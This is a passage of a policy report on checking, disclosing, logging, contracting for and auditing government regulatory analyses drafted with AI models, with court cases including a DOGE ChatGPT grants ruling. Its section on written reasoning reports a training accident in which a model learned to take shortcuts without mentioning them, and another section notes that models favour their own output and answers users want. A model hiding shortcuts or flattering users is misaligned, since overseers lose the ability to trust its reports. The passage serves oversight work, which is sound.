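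A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers work separately, because they can also use the overlap between their lists to estimate roughly how many errors remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 8 errors in the heat analysis, the other finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first found. If the second reviewer also found about half of all the errors, the draft contains about 12 (8 × 6/4). The two lists together cover 10, so about 2 remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The true number of errors is probably higher, since some, such as an omitted study, are hard for any reviewer to see. The method fails if the second reviewer has read the first reviewer's comments.

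All this checking uses up much of the time a model saves. Suppose analysts need 100 hours to write the heat analysis by hand, and an assurer needs 20 to test it. With a model, drafting takes 40 hours, but checking the citations takes 25, and the assurer needs 35 because they must also rebuild the calculation. The total falls from 120 hours to 100, a saving of 17 percent. A vendor who counted only the drafting would advertise a 60 percent saving, and a department that planned its staffing on that figure would have to skip the checks. The actuaries have a modest target of turning a 10-hour process into an 8-hour one with output that is 20 percent better, though Alderson gives no measured results.

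### Models as reviewers

Departments will want to use models as reviewers because a model can read a 300-page analysis in minutes, but models have been no better than people at reviewing. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 passed a larger share of the reports than the human reviewers did. The AI auditor that Bertran and colleagues used was stricter than GPT-5.4. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the auditor had the complete record of each run, including the discarded results, while GPT-5.4 had a finished report.

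Models also tend to favour their own output, as Ascher warned, so a department biases the comparison if it asks a model to choose between a paragraph the model wrote and one an economist wrote. Using a reviewing model from another developer removes the most direct form of this bias, though the two models may still overlook the same problems.

A model's review is best used as a list of possible errors for a person to check. The actuaries already have an AI process that prepares a review document for the reviewing actuary to use. If a model flags 40 possible errors in the heat analysis, 10 of them real, and each flag takes 15 minutes to investigate, the department spends an hour per real error. That time is easily justified for a $1.2 billion rule, but not for a two-page note. If the model flags nothing, that is weak evidence that the draft is free of errors until the department has planted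 errors in old drafts and counted how many the model finds.

### Who checks and who signs

Fourie and colleagues want a named person to answer for each decision a model contributed to, and rule out passing that responsibility to the model. One signature on the cover would not achieve this, because everyone involved could assume someone else had checked the analysis.

Signatures can be specific if they follow the roles in the *AQuA Book*. The analyst signs for each number and its source. The assurer signs a list of the tests done, their results and anything left untested. The approver signs that the work is good enough for this decision, and the minister signs for the decision and the value judgments behind it. Recording the hours spent next to each signature would discourage an approver from signing for 200 pages after a 20-minute skim.

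The assurer also needs some independence from the minister's office, because the commissioner may answer to a minister who badly wants the rule. A department can test this by asking whether anyone in that office could stop or change what the assurer reports, for example by picking the assurer after seeing the draft, deciding whether the assurer is promoted or editing the assurance note. For a major rule, the chief analyst should name the assurer before any results exist, and the department should publish the assurer's note unedited. OIRA's review doesn't provide this independence, because OIRA is part of the White House.

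Outside peer review is worthwhile when a result is close to break-even or the method is new. It is also needed when everyone inside who could check the work reports to the person who wants the rule. The heat rule's estimate of 20 percent is close to its break-even point of about 17. If a panel costs $50,000 and a mistaken rule loses $150 million a year, the panel pays for itself by cutting the chance of that mistake by 1 in 3,000. Delay can cost far more than the fee. If the rule would gain $200 million a year, each month of waiting loses nearly $17 million, so the panel should start on the evidence review while the analysts are still building the cost estimate. Its members need the code and the discarded results as well as the report, or they will be no better able to judge the analysis than the reviewers who passed 78 percent.

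### What the disclosure rules cover

Readers outside the department can judge this checking only if they know a model was involved. Several governments have rules or plans for disclosing AI use, but most cover AI systems, and few cover the documents officials write with them.

Fourie and two colleagues at Stellenbosch University proposed the CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency). Under the transparency principle, officials should state where and how they used a model, briefly if it only improved the language and more fully if it contributed substance. The researchers argue that hiding a model's help is not plagiarism, because there is no other author to steal from. They support disclosure because legitimacy depends on people being able to understand how officials drafted a policy.

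Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has public bodies publish a record of each algorithmic tool in its scope, explaining how the tool works and why they use it. Britain's cross-government Data and AI Ethics Framework of late 2025 also sets expectations for analytical projects on matters such as transparency and accountability, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards*.

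Skerry explains that the Advancing American AI Act, a US law from December 2022, requires agencies to keep a public inventory of their current and planned uses of AI. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Transportation Department's published plans show it using AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether each commenter supports a proposed rule. But someone who commented on a particular rule can't learn from such an entry whether a model read their comment.

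Australia's government-wide AI plan, from the Digital Transformation Agency, aims for all agencies to track and report their AI use. It also schedules work from December 2025 to December 2026 on "clear expectations of external service providers".

Of three relevant bills in the US Congress, only one is about disclosure. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the REAL Act (H.R. 6571), which has a sponsor from each party and would require federal officials to disclose AI-generated content in their publications. The other two would expand the use of AI. H.R. 7226 would have OMB run a yearly AI review of existing rules and let each agency decide what to do about the results, according to FedScoop (2026). AIP's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act* (2026) lists two co-sponsors for that bill, both Republicans. H.R. 67 would add AI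 to agencies' reviews of old rules and to their handling of mass comments. Any of the three bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it cover a drafted analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT principles | No, they are an academic proposal | Yes |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Yes for central departments, as government policy but not as statute | Rarely, because they cover tools that deal with the public or strongly influence decisions about it |
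| UK Data and AI Ethics Framework | It is guidance that departments should follow | Yes, as part of an analytical project |
| US AI inventories | Yes, by statute | No, they list uses of AI and not the resulting documents |
| Australian expectations of suppliers | Only if agencies write them into contracts | They could, if the contract is for a report |
| REAL Act | No, it is a bill | Yes, if officials publish the analysis |
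| H.R. 7226 and H.R. 67 | No, they are bills | No, they concern the use of AI to review rules and comments |

An official who drafts the heat memo with a chatbot could therefore comply with every binding rule in the table without telling the memo's readers that AI was used. Outsiders have had to sue to learn about agencies' use of AI. Skerry reports that in October 2025 the National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Department of Education over its apparent use of AI to review and answer comments, and the Democracy Forward Foundation sued four agencies for records on SweetREX and other AI used in deregulation. The second case was still unresolved in May 2026. Skerry proposes instead that every document written wholly or partly by AI carry a clear notice.

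### A disclosure statement for the rest-break rule

The statement disclosing AI use at the end of the CRAFT paper is a good starting point. It lists what a model did, such as gathering sources and producing the first draft of a table. Fourie and colleagues then confirm that they verified all factual claims and sources, and take responsibility for the content. They don't name the model or explain how they checked its work, and a reader of the heat analysis would need to know both. A statement for that analysis might read as follows, with invented names and the figures from earlier examples.

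> **Use of AI in this analysis.** Department staff used Model X (version of 4 March 2027) to screen 2,000 abstracts, extract results from 57 studies a second time, and write the code for the cost calculation. The model did not choose the discount rates, the compliance rate or the preferred option. An analyst extracted the same results by hand and resolved every difference with a colleague, and a second team recalculated the totals without the model. Staff confirmed that all 200 cited works exist. They compared the 25 sentences that the conclusion depends on, and 30 of the other 175, with the sources. The result depends on the estimate that rest breaks prevent 20 percent of the harm from heat. If they prevent less than about 17 percent, the rule costs more than it saves. We read 300 of the 1,749 abstracts that the model discarded and found no relevant study. The rest could still contain about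 17 relevant studies, and if those found much weaker effects, the rule would cost more than it saves. Dana Ruiz is responsible for the estimates. Tom Akers, who does not report to the Secretary's office, is responsible for the checks. The work log, without the medical records, is on the department's website.

The paragraph about the 17 studies tells an outside economist what they most need to know, but someone will want to cut it because the growers' association could use it as an argument. A department unwilling to publish it should read more of the discarded abstracts. If a model only corrected a memo's grammar, a one-sentence disclosure would be enough.

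### What the work log must hold

The statement is a summary, and the work log has to support it. Skerry quotes a legal analysis by Governing for Impact which suggests that a court may ask an agency how staff prompted a model and how they validated its responses. Nobody will remember that two years later. The log should hold:

- every prompt, with the standing instructions, the attached documents and any stored memory
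- the model's name, version and settings, the tools it could use, and the date and time of each request
- a copy of every source the model retrieved, or its address and a hash (a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file)
- the data and code, with the results of every specification, including the discarded ones
- each answer as the model gave it, followed by the human edits, with the editor's name and reasons
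- the checks, the errors they found, the hours they took and any disagreement between the analyst and the assurer

Software should record the first five automatically, in a log that staff can add to but not delete from. An official who assembles the log afterwards will tend to leave out the failed attempts, which an assurer needs in order to spot a result that someone chose for its direction.

An analysis can have a complete log and still be wrong. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about an organisation's policies and records its evidence, versions and times. In a test of 600 tasks, the version with full auditing produced every field needed to reconstruct a decision, and all its citations led to passages it had retrieved. It gave the right answer on only 53.8 percent of tasks, compared with 53.3 percent without the audit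 step. Always answering "needs review" would have been right on 45 percent. The test used a small model and short, illustrative policies, so these scores don't show how well a leading model would do. The log is still useful because an assurer can use it to trace a wrong answer to its cause.

### Why the model's written reasoning is an incomplete record

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text, often called a chain of thought, can become a misleading record of what the model did. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that a training run mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so the fall did not mean that it took fewer. Google gives this as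 an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Suppose a model has no source for the compliance rate in the heat analysis and guesses. If its reasoning includes "no data found, assume 75 percent", the assurer can catch the guess in seconds. After training like that in Google's accident, the model's reasoning might not mention the guess, and would look cleaner as a result. The assurer can't tell from the text which kind of model wrote it.

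*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) describes a similar finding. In one experiment, reordering multiple-choice options changed models' answers in up to 36 percent of cases, but their explanations never mentioned the order. Others think critics ask too much of a model's written reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* treats it as a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning, and argues that it can be useful without recording every step. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that models' explanations help observers predict how the models will behave.

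The log should keep the model's reasoning because it can be informative, and the assurer should read it for any mention of a guess and follow that up. The reasoning can also be incomplete, so the assurer still has to trace the number to a source even if no guess is mentioned.

The US government's wording on explaining AI decisions has become more realistic. In its March 2026 draft AI contract clause, GSA asked contractors for the rationale behind a system's decisions (Fox Rothschild, *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean*, 2026). In the final clause, it asks for a summary of recorded actions and warns that this is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning" (quoted in Zava, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, 2026).

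### What a contract has to secure

A department that buys a model can log only what the vendor lets it see. It needs to know which version answered each request, which standing instructions applied and when either changed. It also needs the right to test the system as its own staff use it. Given Google's accident, it should ask whether the developer penalised anything the model wrote in its reasoning.

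*FAR from the APA*, a 2026 essay by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, argues that normal purchasing rules hinder agencies and courts from learning how an AI model was trained. The argument starts from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), under which an agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. A model may have absorbed such a factor from its training data, for example a stereotype about farmworkers, and an agency that uses the model then relies on it unknowingly. Agencies and courts need at least some information about the training to find out whether this has happened.

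Agencies usually buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers commercial products and treats the government like any other customer. They may ask a vendor for its training data, audit logs or weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), but Part 12 is badly suited to compelling disclosure. Goodwin and Salem therefore want agencies to buy AI for rulemaking under Part 15, which is slower but lets them negotiate their own terms. The two judged OMB's memos and GSA's March draft failures because both tried to add special duties to commercial purchases.

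GSA's final AI contract clause takes precedence over conflicting commercial terms, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Zava reports that the government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system as configured for its users, and that contractors must supply a summary of intermediate actions, retrieval sources and switches between models, as far as the system records them. Before replacing a model, a contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to offer its successor alongside it for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. If another company controls when the model is retired, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor.

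Training data and weights would probably help an agency less than Goodwin and Salem hope. Nobody can read that much text, and the weights don't show an assurer why the heat estimate fell from 20 percent to 16. An assurer would learn more by running the request again with one detail changed. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA's June draft excused contractors from disclosing weights, source code and trade secrets. That exemption does little harm for this purpose. Audit logs matter much more, and the essay is right that an agency shouldn't depend on a vendor's goodwill. The trade group NetChoice objected that an earlier draft eroded a purchasing programme meant to offer commercial products on commercial terms. That objection is fair for a spell-checker, but a tool that helps decide a $1.2 billion rule needs stricter terms.

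Officials could also misuse the rights in the clause. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must still supply documentation tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the wording leaves some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor". A department should therefore log its requests to the vendor, including any request to change how the model answers.

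Even a good contract leaves two practical problems. First, a vendor can retire a model before a rule is finished. Zava notes that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, while OIRA's review alone can take 90 days. By the time an outsider questions the heat estimate, nobody may be able to rerun the model, so the log has to include the model's answers. Second, the clause requires contractors to delete government data, including backups, when a contract ends, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. The department should export its log before the contract ends.

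The larger gap is that, according to Will, the GSA clause does not cover AI that contractors use internally unless the government receives or uses the tool or the contracting officer decides otherwise. The clause would not protect an American agency that commissioned a report like Deloitte's. The agency would have to write its own contract term requiring the contractor to submit a disclosure statement and a work log with the report, and allowing the agency to withhold payment if either is missing.

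### Objections to disclosure

Disclosing the use of AI can make people trust a sound analysis less. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about bias can make people discount accurate information. A growers' association could quote the first line of the heat statement and ignore the rest. Staff who expect that reaction may hide their use of AI, which is worse. Secrecy only postpones the loss of trust, and increases it if an outsider finds the fault first, as happened to Deloitte in Australia. A department can reduce the temptation to hide AI use by accepting disclosed use as ordinary work and treating failure to disclose as misconduct.

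Confidentiality is a better objection to publishing prompts. Officials need to explore bad ideas in private, and a full set of prompts might reveal that the secretary asked for the cheapest rule that would survive in court. If every prompt were public, officials would move those conversations to the telephone or personal accounts, where no log exists. Separating facts from advice, as described earlier, lets the department publish the log of the sessions used to produce the estimates, which never contained the secretary's wishes. It can seal the log of the sessions used to draft the advice and let an independent auditor read it. Some estimates will reveal options that the secretary has not announced, and the department can withhold those estimates until the decision.

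The third danger is boilerplate. If every document carries the line "AI tools may have assisted in preparing this report", readers will learn to skip it, and officials will have complied without disclosing anything useful. This is more likely when a rule requires a notice but doesn't specify its contents. The rule should require details specific to each document, starting with the numbers the model affected and what the checks found. An editor can then test a statement by checking whether it would also be true in another department's report. If it would, the analyst should rewrite it.

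## Audits, courts and corrections after publication

Even a very specific disclosure statement is the department's own account of its work. Others can test that account after publication, but what they find depends heavily on which records they can get.

### Who can check, and what they can obtain

| Who checks | What they can obtain | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| National auditor | Nearly all of a department's records | Publish findings and report to the legislature |
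| Inspector general of a US agency | The agency's records, and a contractor's by subpoena | Report to the agency head and Congress |
| Legislature | Documents and testimony, if a majority wants them | Hold hearings, cut funds or overturn a rule |
| Court | The record behind a decision, and sometimes emails and sworn testimony | Strike the decision down or send it back |
| Outside researcher | Published material, and whatever a freedom of information request yields | Publicise a fault, request a correction or help someone sue |

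Outsiders have the least access, but they found the errors in all five citation cases because anyone can look up a reference. They could not have found 99 discarded specifications, or a prompt that mentioned what the secretary wanted. American freedom of information law lets agencies withhold many internal deliberations, which may include prompts.

Auditors can see such material, but they examine few analyses closely. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports on every major rule within 15 days of receiving it, but it covers whether the agency took the required steps, such as preparing a cost-benefit analysis, and not whether the estimates are right. Britain's National Audit Office is independent of ministers, and its head is an officer of the House of Commons, according to its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026). The law bars it from questioning the merits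 of a policy's objectives, so it could report that the heat rule's 20 percent figure has no source, but not that the rule is a bad idea.

### The test for arbitrary action

American courts can strike down an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. An agency must "examine the relevant data and articulate a satisfactory explanation" (quoted by Gilbert Orbea and Emily Froude on Notice & Comment). The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). An agency fails this test if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It also fails if its conclusion is too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of opinion.

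In that case, the government had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, largely because it expected drivers to detach the belts. It lost partly because it never considered requiring airbags alone. A forklift analysis that never looked at training without sensors would have much the same fault, whoever wrote it. But if the studies support anything from 15 to 20 percent and the department gives a good reason for choosing 20, a court will normally accept that figure without deciding whether it is the best estimate, even though the heat rule loses money at 15.

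Courts have reviewed computer models for decades. They accept that a model simplifies, but they intervene when it doesn't fit the problem. In 1994, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the EPA for applying a standard model of how gases spread to a chemical that did not behave as the model assumed.

The same court has been stricter about secrecy. In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), it held that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. In 2007 it threw out parts of a rule on truck drivers' hours because the public had no chance to comment on how the agency's crash-risk model worked. In 2008 it faulted the Federal Communications Commission for publishing staff studies with passages blacked out. These precedents may not last. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now on the Supreme Court, wrote in the 2008 case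 that the disclosure requirement has little basis in the text of the APA.

Outside experts could read the equations in those older models. Nobody can read a language model that way, so the nearest equivalent is to read its prompts, the documents it retrieved and the code. If a model wrote the code for the heat calculation, the department can publish that code, and the earlier court cases apply well. But if the model supplied the compliance rate without a source or calculation, the department has no method to publish.

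### An invented source, an unrepeatable result and a sound draft

An invented source is easy to prove but doesn't always decide a case, because the APA requires courts to consider whether an error did harm. If the heat rule's 20 percent came from a nonexistent study, the department would have no evidence for the number that makes the benefits exceed the costs, and a court would probably strike down the rule. If the department cited the study only for a remark about last summer's weather, the court would probably uphold the rule, though the judge might trust the rest of the analysis less. In *Hennepin County v. HHS*, the missing articles were one weakness among several.

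Suppose the vendor has retired the model that wrote the heat calculation. If the department kept the code and data, an outsider can run them and get the same $200 million, so losing the model hardly matters. But if the 20 percent came from a chat answer, and new runs give anything from 10 to 30, the department can't explain why it used 20, even though that figure may be correct. The truck-driver case suggests that this is a serious legal weakness. The department can't fix it by presenting a new calculation in court, because judges assess the reasons an agency gave when it made the decision. It would have to redo the analysis and reissue the decision.

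A published explanation written entirely by a model would pass the *State Farm* test, judged on its contents, if every source were real, the code ran and an economist had checked each step. An opponent would have to show that officials never did the reasoning themselves, which is difficult because courts have generally refused since *United States v. Morgan* (1941) to question officials about how they made up their minds.

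### Whether AI drafting is itself a legal defect

Those who see no defect in AI-written explanations can cite the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel write that "nothing in the APA prohibits" computational tools, even for recommending policy choices, in a passage that Notice & Comment reproduces. They also warn that greater efficiency may mean less transparency. Secretaries have always signed explanations that junior staff wrote, and no court treats that as a fault.

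A secretary can ask a junior lawyer to explain the reasoning behind a paragraph. But Lee reports that Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, told Bloomberg Environment that people generally can't understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. The Center for Progressive Reform similarly says that the government probably doesn't fully know how Google trained Gemini, the main model behind SweetREX.

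Others worry more about the officials than about the model. The APA requires policymakers to give cogent written reasons, which Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, describe as often complicated and slow work. That makes it tempting to delegate the writing to AI, but writing out their reasons is also how officials discover that those reasons are bad. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, as saying that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking". Dooling's contribution to Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* also argues that AI systems can't make "values-laden policy decisions" and that a "human in the loop" is an impoverished idea of what agencies owe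 the public.

Dooling's objection is strong if the model chose the policy but weak if it only wrote up the choice. If officials recorded their reasons for the rest-break rule before using a chatbot, the model only put those reasons into prose. If they picked the outcome and then had a model find reasons, the published text describes reasoning that nobody did. The text could be identical in both cases, so a court would need the drafts and prompts to tell which had happened. Ascher wants agency reviewers to read the prompts alongside the output for a similar reason, because a prompt can show that someone led the model to its answer. Ascher does not suggest that courts could enforce this. National Law Review expects legal challenges over reasoned explanation and over whether a human in the loop is meaningful oversight.

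Under current law, AI drafting is probably not a defect in itself. An agency is at legal risk when its argument includes a step that no official can defend without consulting the model again.

### The ruling on humanities grants

In April 2025, DOGE staff ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the staff chose which grants to end, and is the fullest judicial account of officials relying on a chatbot.

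The endowment's own staff had rated its grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox of DOGE then looked for more grants to end among those the staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required an answer under 120 characters that began with yes or no. Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of Roman laws, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the preservation of Boston Pops concert recordings. The endowment's acting chair, whose name was on the termination letters, did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT. The chair was later shown some of ChatGPT's reasons and agreed that they did not make sense.

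McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the grant terminations were unlawful on three grounds. They violated freedom of speech because DOGE penalised viewpoints and a perceived association with the Biden administration. They violated equal protection because DOGE used characteristics such as race, religion and sex as criteria. DOGE also had no legal authority to end the grants. The order permanently bars the government from giving effect to the terminations, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

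None of these grounds makes it unlawful to use ChatGPT. McMahon left the APA claims undecided, so the ruling is not a precedent on whether AI-assisted reasoning is arbitrary. The government would probably have lost on the same grounds if an intern had sorted the descriptions by hand using the same question.

McMahon's reasoning about the AI is still useful. The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had made any viewpoint-based classification. McMahon answered, "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT." Officials had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT.

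McMahon also thought it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred that the two men wanted reasons to end grants, and had supplied them. The opinion cites no test of the judge's inference. Someone could have tested it easily by asking ChatGPT about the same grants again in neutral words, with a definition of DEI. The phrase "at all" makes a yes more likely even if a model doesn't tailor its answers to what the user wants.

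The dispute over documents matters most to an auditor. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, the keyword searches or who had applied the criteria. About 3,700 more followed after the court ordered the government to add to the record and allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence. Anyone who had relied on the first set would have concluded that AI played no part.

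### Asking for a correction

A person who can't afford to sue can ask the agency to correct the analysis. The Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in 2000 as a short section of a spending law, requires agencies to let affected people "seek and obtain" correction of information they have published. Under OMB's guidelines, influential analyses must be transparent enough for a qualified outsider to reproduce them. Since 2019 OMB has also told agencies to answer requests within 120 days and to show OMB their draft answers first. A requester who loses can appeal only to the same agency.

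Agencies receive few substantive correction requests under the Act, and they often decline to change anything. GAO found in 2006 that businesses, trade groups and other profit-making organisations had sent more than half of the substantive requests in the two fiscal years it studied. Courts have given requesters little help. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a case about government statements on salt and blood pressure, a federal appeals court held that the Act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information.

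A correction request works best for a narrow fault that anyone can confirm. If the growers' economist finds that the source for the heat rule's 20 percent figure does not exist, the economist can cite the page, describe the failed search and ask for a recalculated result. A request works badly when the fault is hidden framing and every sentence is true. The department should leave the original analysis online beside the corrected one and date both, because people who have already quoted the $200 million figure need to know which version they used.

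### What auditors are told to ask

Audit committees inside departments could find faults before an opponent does, but their guidance points them elsewhere. The National Audit Office suggests that they ask whether:

- someone is clearly accountable for AI use, including AI inside a supplier's product
- the organisation has written principles on transparency and traceability
- managers have evidence for deciding whether to stop, expand or redesign a pilot
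- anyone is managing the risks of relying too much on automation and losing institutional knowledge.

These questions are sensible, but they don't cover whether a cited study exists or whether a second team can reproduce an estimate. The gap is understandable, because the guide has to cover everything from passport gates to fraud detection. GAO's 2021 accountability framework has a similar gap. Its questions for auditors concern the governance, data, performance and monitoring of AI systems, and a department could answer them all well and still publish a bad impact analysis.

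The National Audit Office has observed that office software now includes AI that users don't always notice. A department's list of AI-assisted analyses will therefore be incomplete. The Office also found that faster individual tasks have not yet produced the large savings people promised, so a department shouldn't count on those savings to pay for auditing documents.

### A yearly audit

A committee could also ask how many of last year's published analyses had a serious fault. Answering this requires an audit of the documents themselves. The audit design below uses invented numbers for a labour department that publishes 600 analyses a year, 20 of them for decisions worth more than $100 million.

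1. Publish a list of all 600, whether or not they disclose any use of AI.
2. Define a serious fault before drawing the sample. It could be an error that changes which option looks best or turns a net gain into a net loss, or an invented source for a claim that the conclusion depends on.
3. Audit all 20 of the largest, and 60 of the other 580 at random. A random 60 from the whole list would include only about two of the largest.
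4. Confirm that every cited work exists, compare the sentences that carry the conclusion with their sources, and have someone who hasn't seen the main result recalculate it.
5. Where the work log shows that a model contributed to an estimate, run a paired-prompt test on the political principal's preference.
6. Publish the number of faults of each kind on a date fixed in advance, with separate rates for the largest analyses and the rest.

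The auditors should do the fourth step without knowing which analyses involved AI. The department can then compare the two groups fairly, and it may find that people working alone make just as many serious errors.

If the auditors find no serious fault in the 60 analyses, the true rate could still be about 5 percent, by the 3/n rule of thumb. If 5 percent of a very large number of analyses were faulty, a random sample of 60 would contain no faulty ones about 5 percent of the time (0.95^60 = 0.046). In this department, about 26 of the 580 analyses could be faulty.

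| Serious faults in 60 analyses | Measured rate | Plausible true rate, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Up to 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 1 to 14% |
| 6 | 10% | 4 to 21% |

These ranges hold only if the auditors notice every fault in the analyses they read. If they catch only 80 percent and find no faults in the sample, the true rate could still be about 6 percent. Because the ranges overlap so much, a fall from six faults one year to three the next would be weak evidence of improvement. The department would need to audit about 430 analyses each year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall from 10 to 5 percent. If it audits 60 a year, it should combine several years of results before claiming progress.

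Auditors will be unable to check some analyses because staff kept no log or data. If they can check 50 out of 60 analyses and find 2 faulty, the measured fault rate is 4 percent. If the other 10 were all faulty too, the rate would be 12 out of 60, or 20 percent. The department should publish both figures, because otherwise an office could lower its measured fault rate by losing its records.

The audit can also detect slant that isn't visible in any single document. Before the checking starts, someone outside the audit team should write down the secretary's position on each subject. Honest mistakes should favour that position about half the time. Suppose the auditors find 14 numerical errors, each in a different analysis, and 12 favour what the secretary had publicly asked for. Chance alone would produce 12 or more favourable errors less than 1 percent of the time. The pattern wouldn't prove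 that anyone slanted the work on purpose. Officials may simply look harder for mistakes in results they dislike, which would also give the secretary slanted advice.

If auditing each of the 80 analyses takes 40 hours on average, the full audit takes 3,200 hours, or about a year of work for two people. At $80 an hour, that costs $256,000, which is small compared with the loss from one mistaken rule the size of the heat rule.

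### When the office that runs the audit wanted the slant

An office that wants a slanted result can get one without falsifying the audit. It can define a serious fault narrowly, leave an embarrassing analysis off the list, choose a friendly auditor or delay publication until the decision is hard to reverse. It can also supply an incomplete file, as the government did in the humanities case.

Inspectors general have some legal protection against this, but it has proved weak. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Complaints under the order on gold standard science are no better protected, since they go to an appointee of the agency head.

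The department, or a legislature that distrusts it, can take the vulnerable steps out of the department's control before anyone knows the results. The national auditor can keep the list and draw the sample with a public lottery number, a national archive can hold the work logs or at least their hashes, and a statute can fix the publication date. The auditor should report to the legislature, as the National Audit Office and GAO do, because a minister can't dismiss the head of either.

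A legislature controlled by the minister's party may still ignore the findings. Courts are then the main remaining check. They act only if someone with a legal stake sues, but they can reject a false explanation. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to accept the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was not the real one. McMahon quotes the Court's demand for "genuine justifications for important decisions". A secretary who dislikes the heat rule may often be free to reject it openly on policy grounds. It is much harder to defend lowering the estimate from 20 percent to 16 and then claiming that the evidence required the rejection, provided a record of the change survives.

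Even without that record, outside researchers can look up the sources, recalculate the result from the parameter table, and put the same question to several models with the secretary's preference reversed. If they get 20 percent where the department published 16, they can't prove why the figures differ, but they can show that the rule's break-even point lies between the two and ask the department to explain its number in public. They need the data and assumptions to do this, so the duty to publish them has to be in law before the dispute begins.
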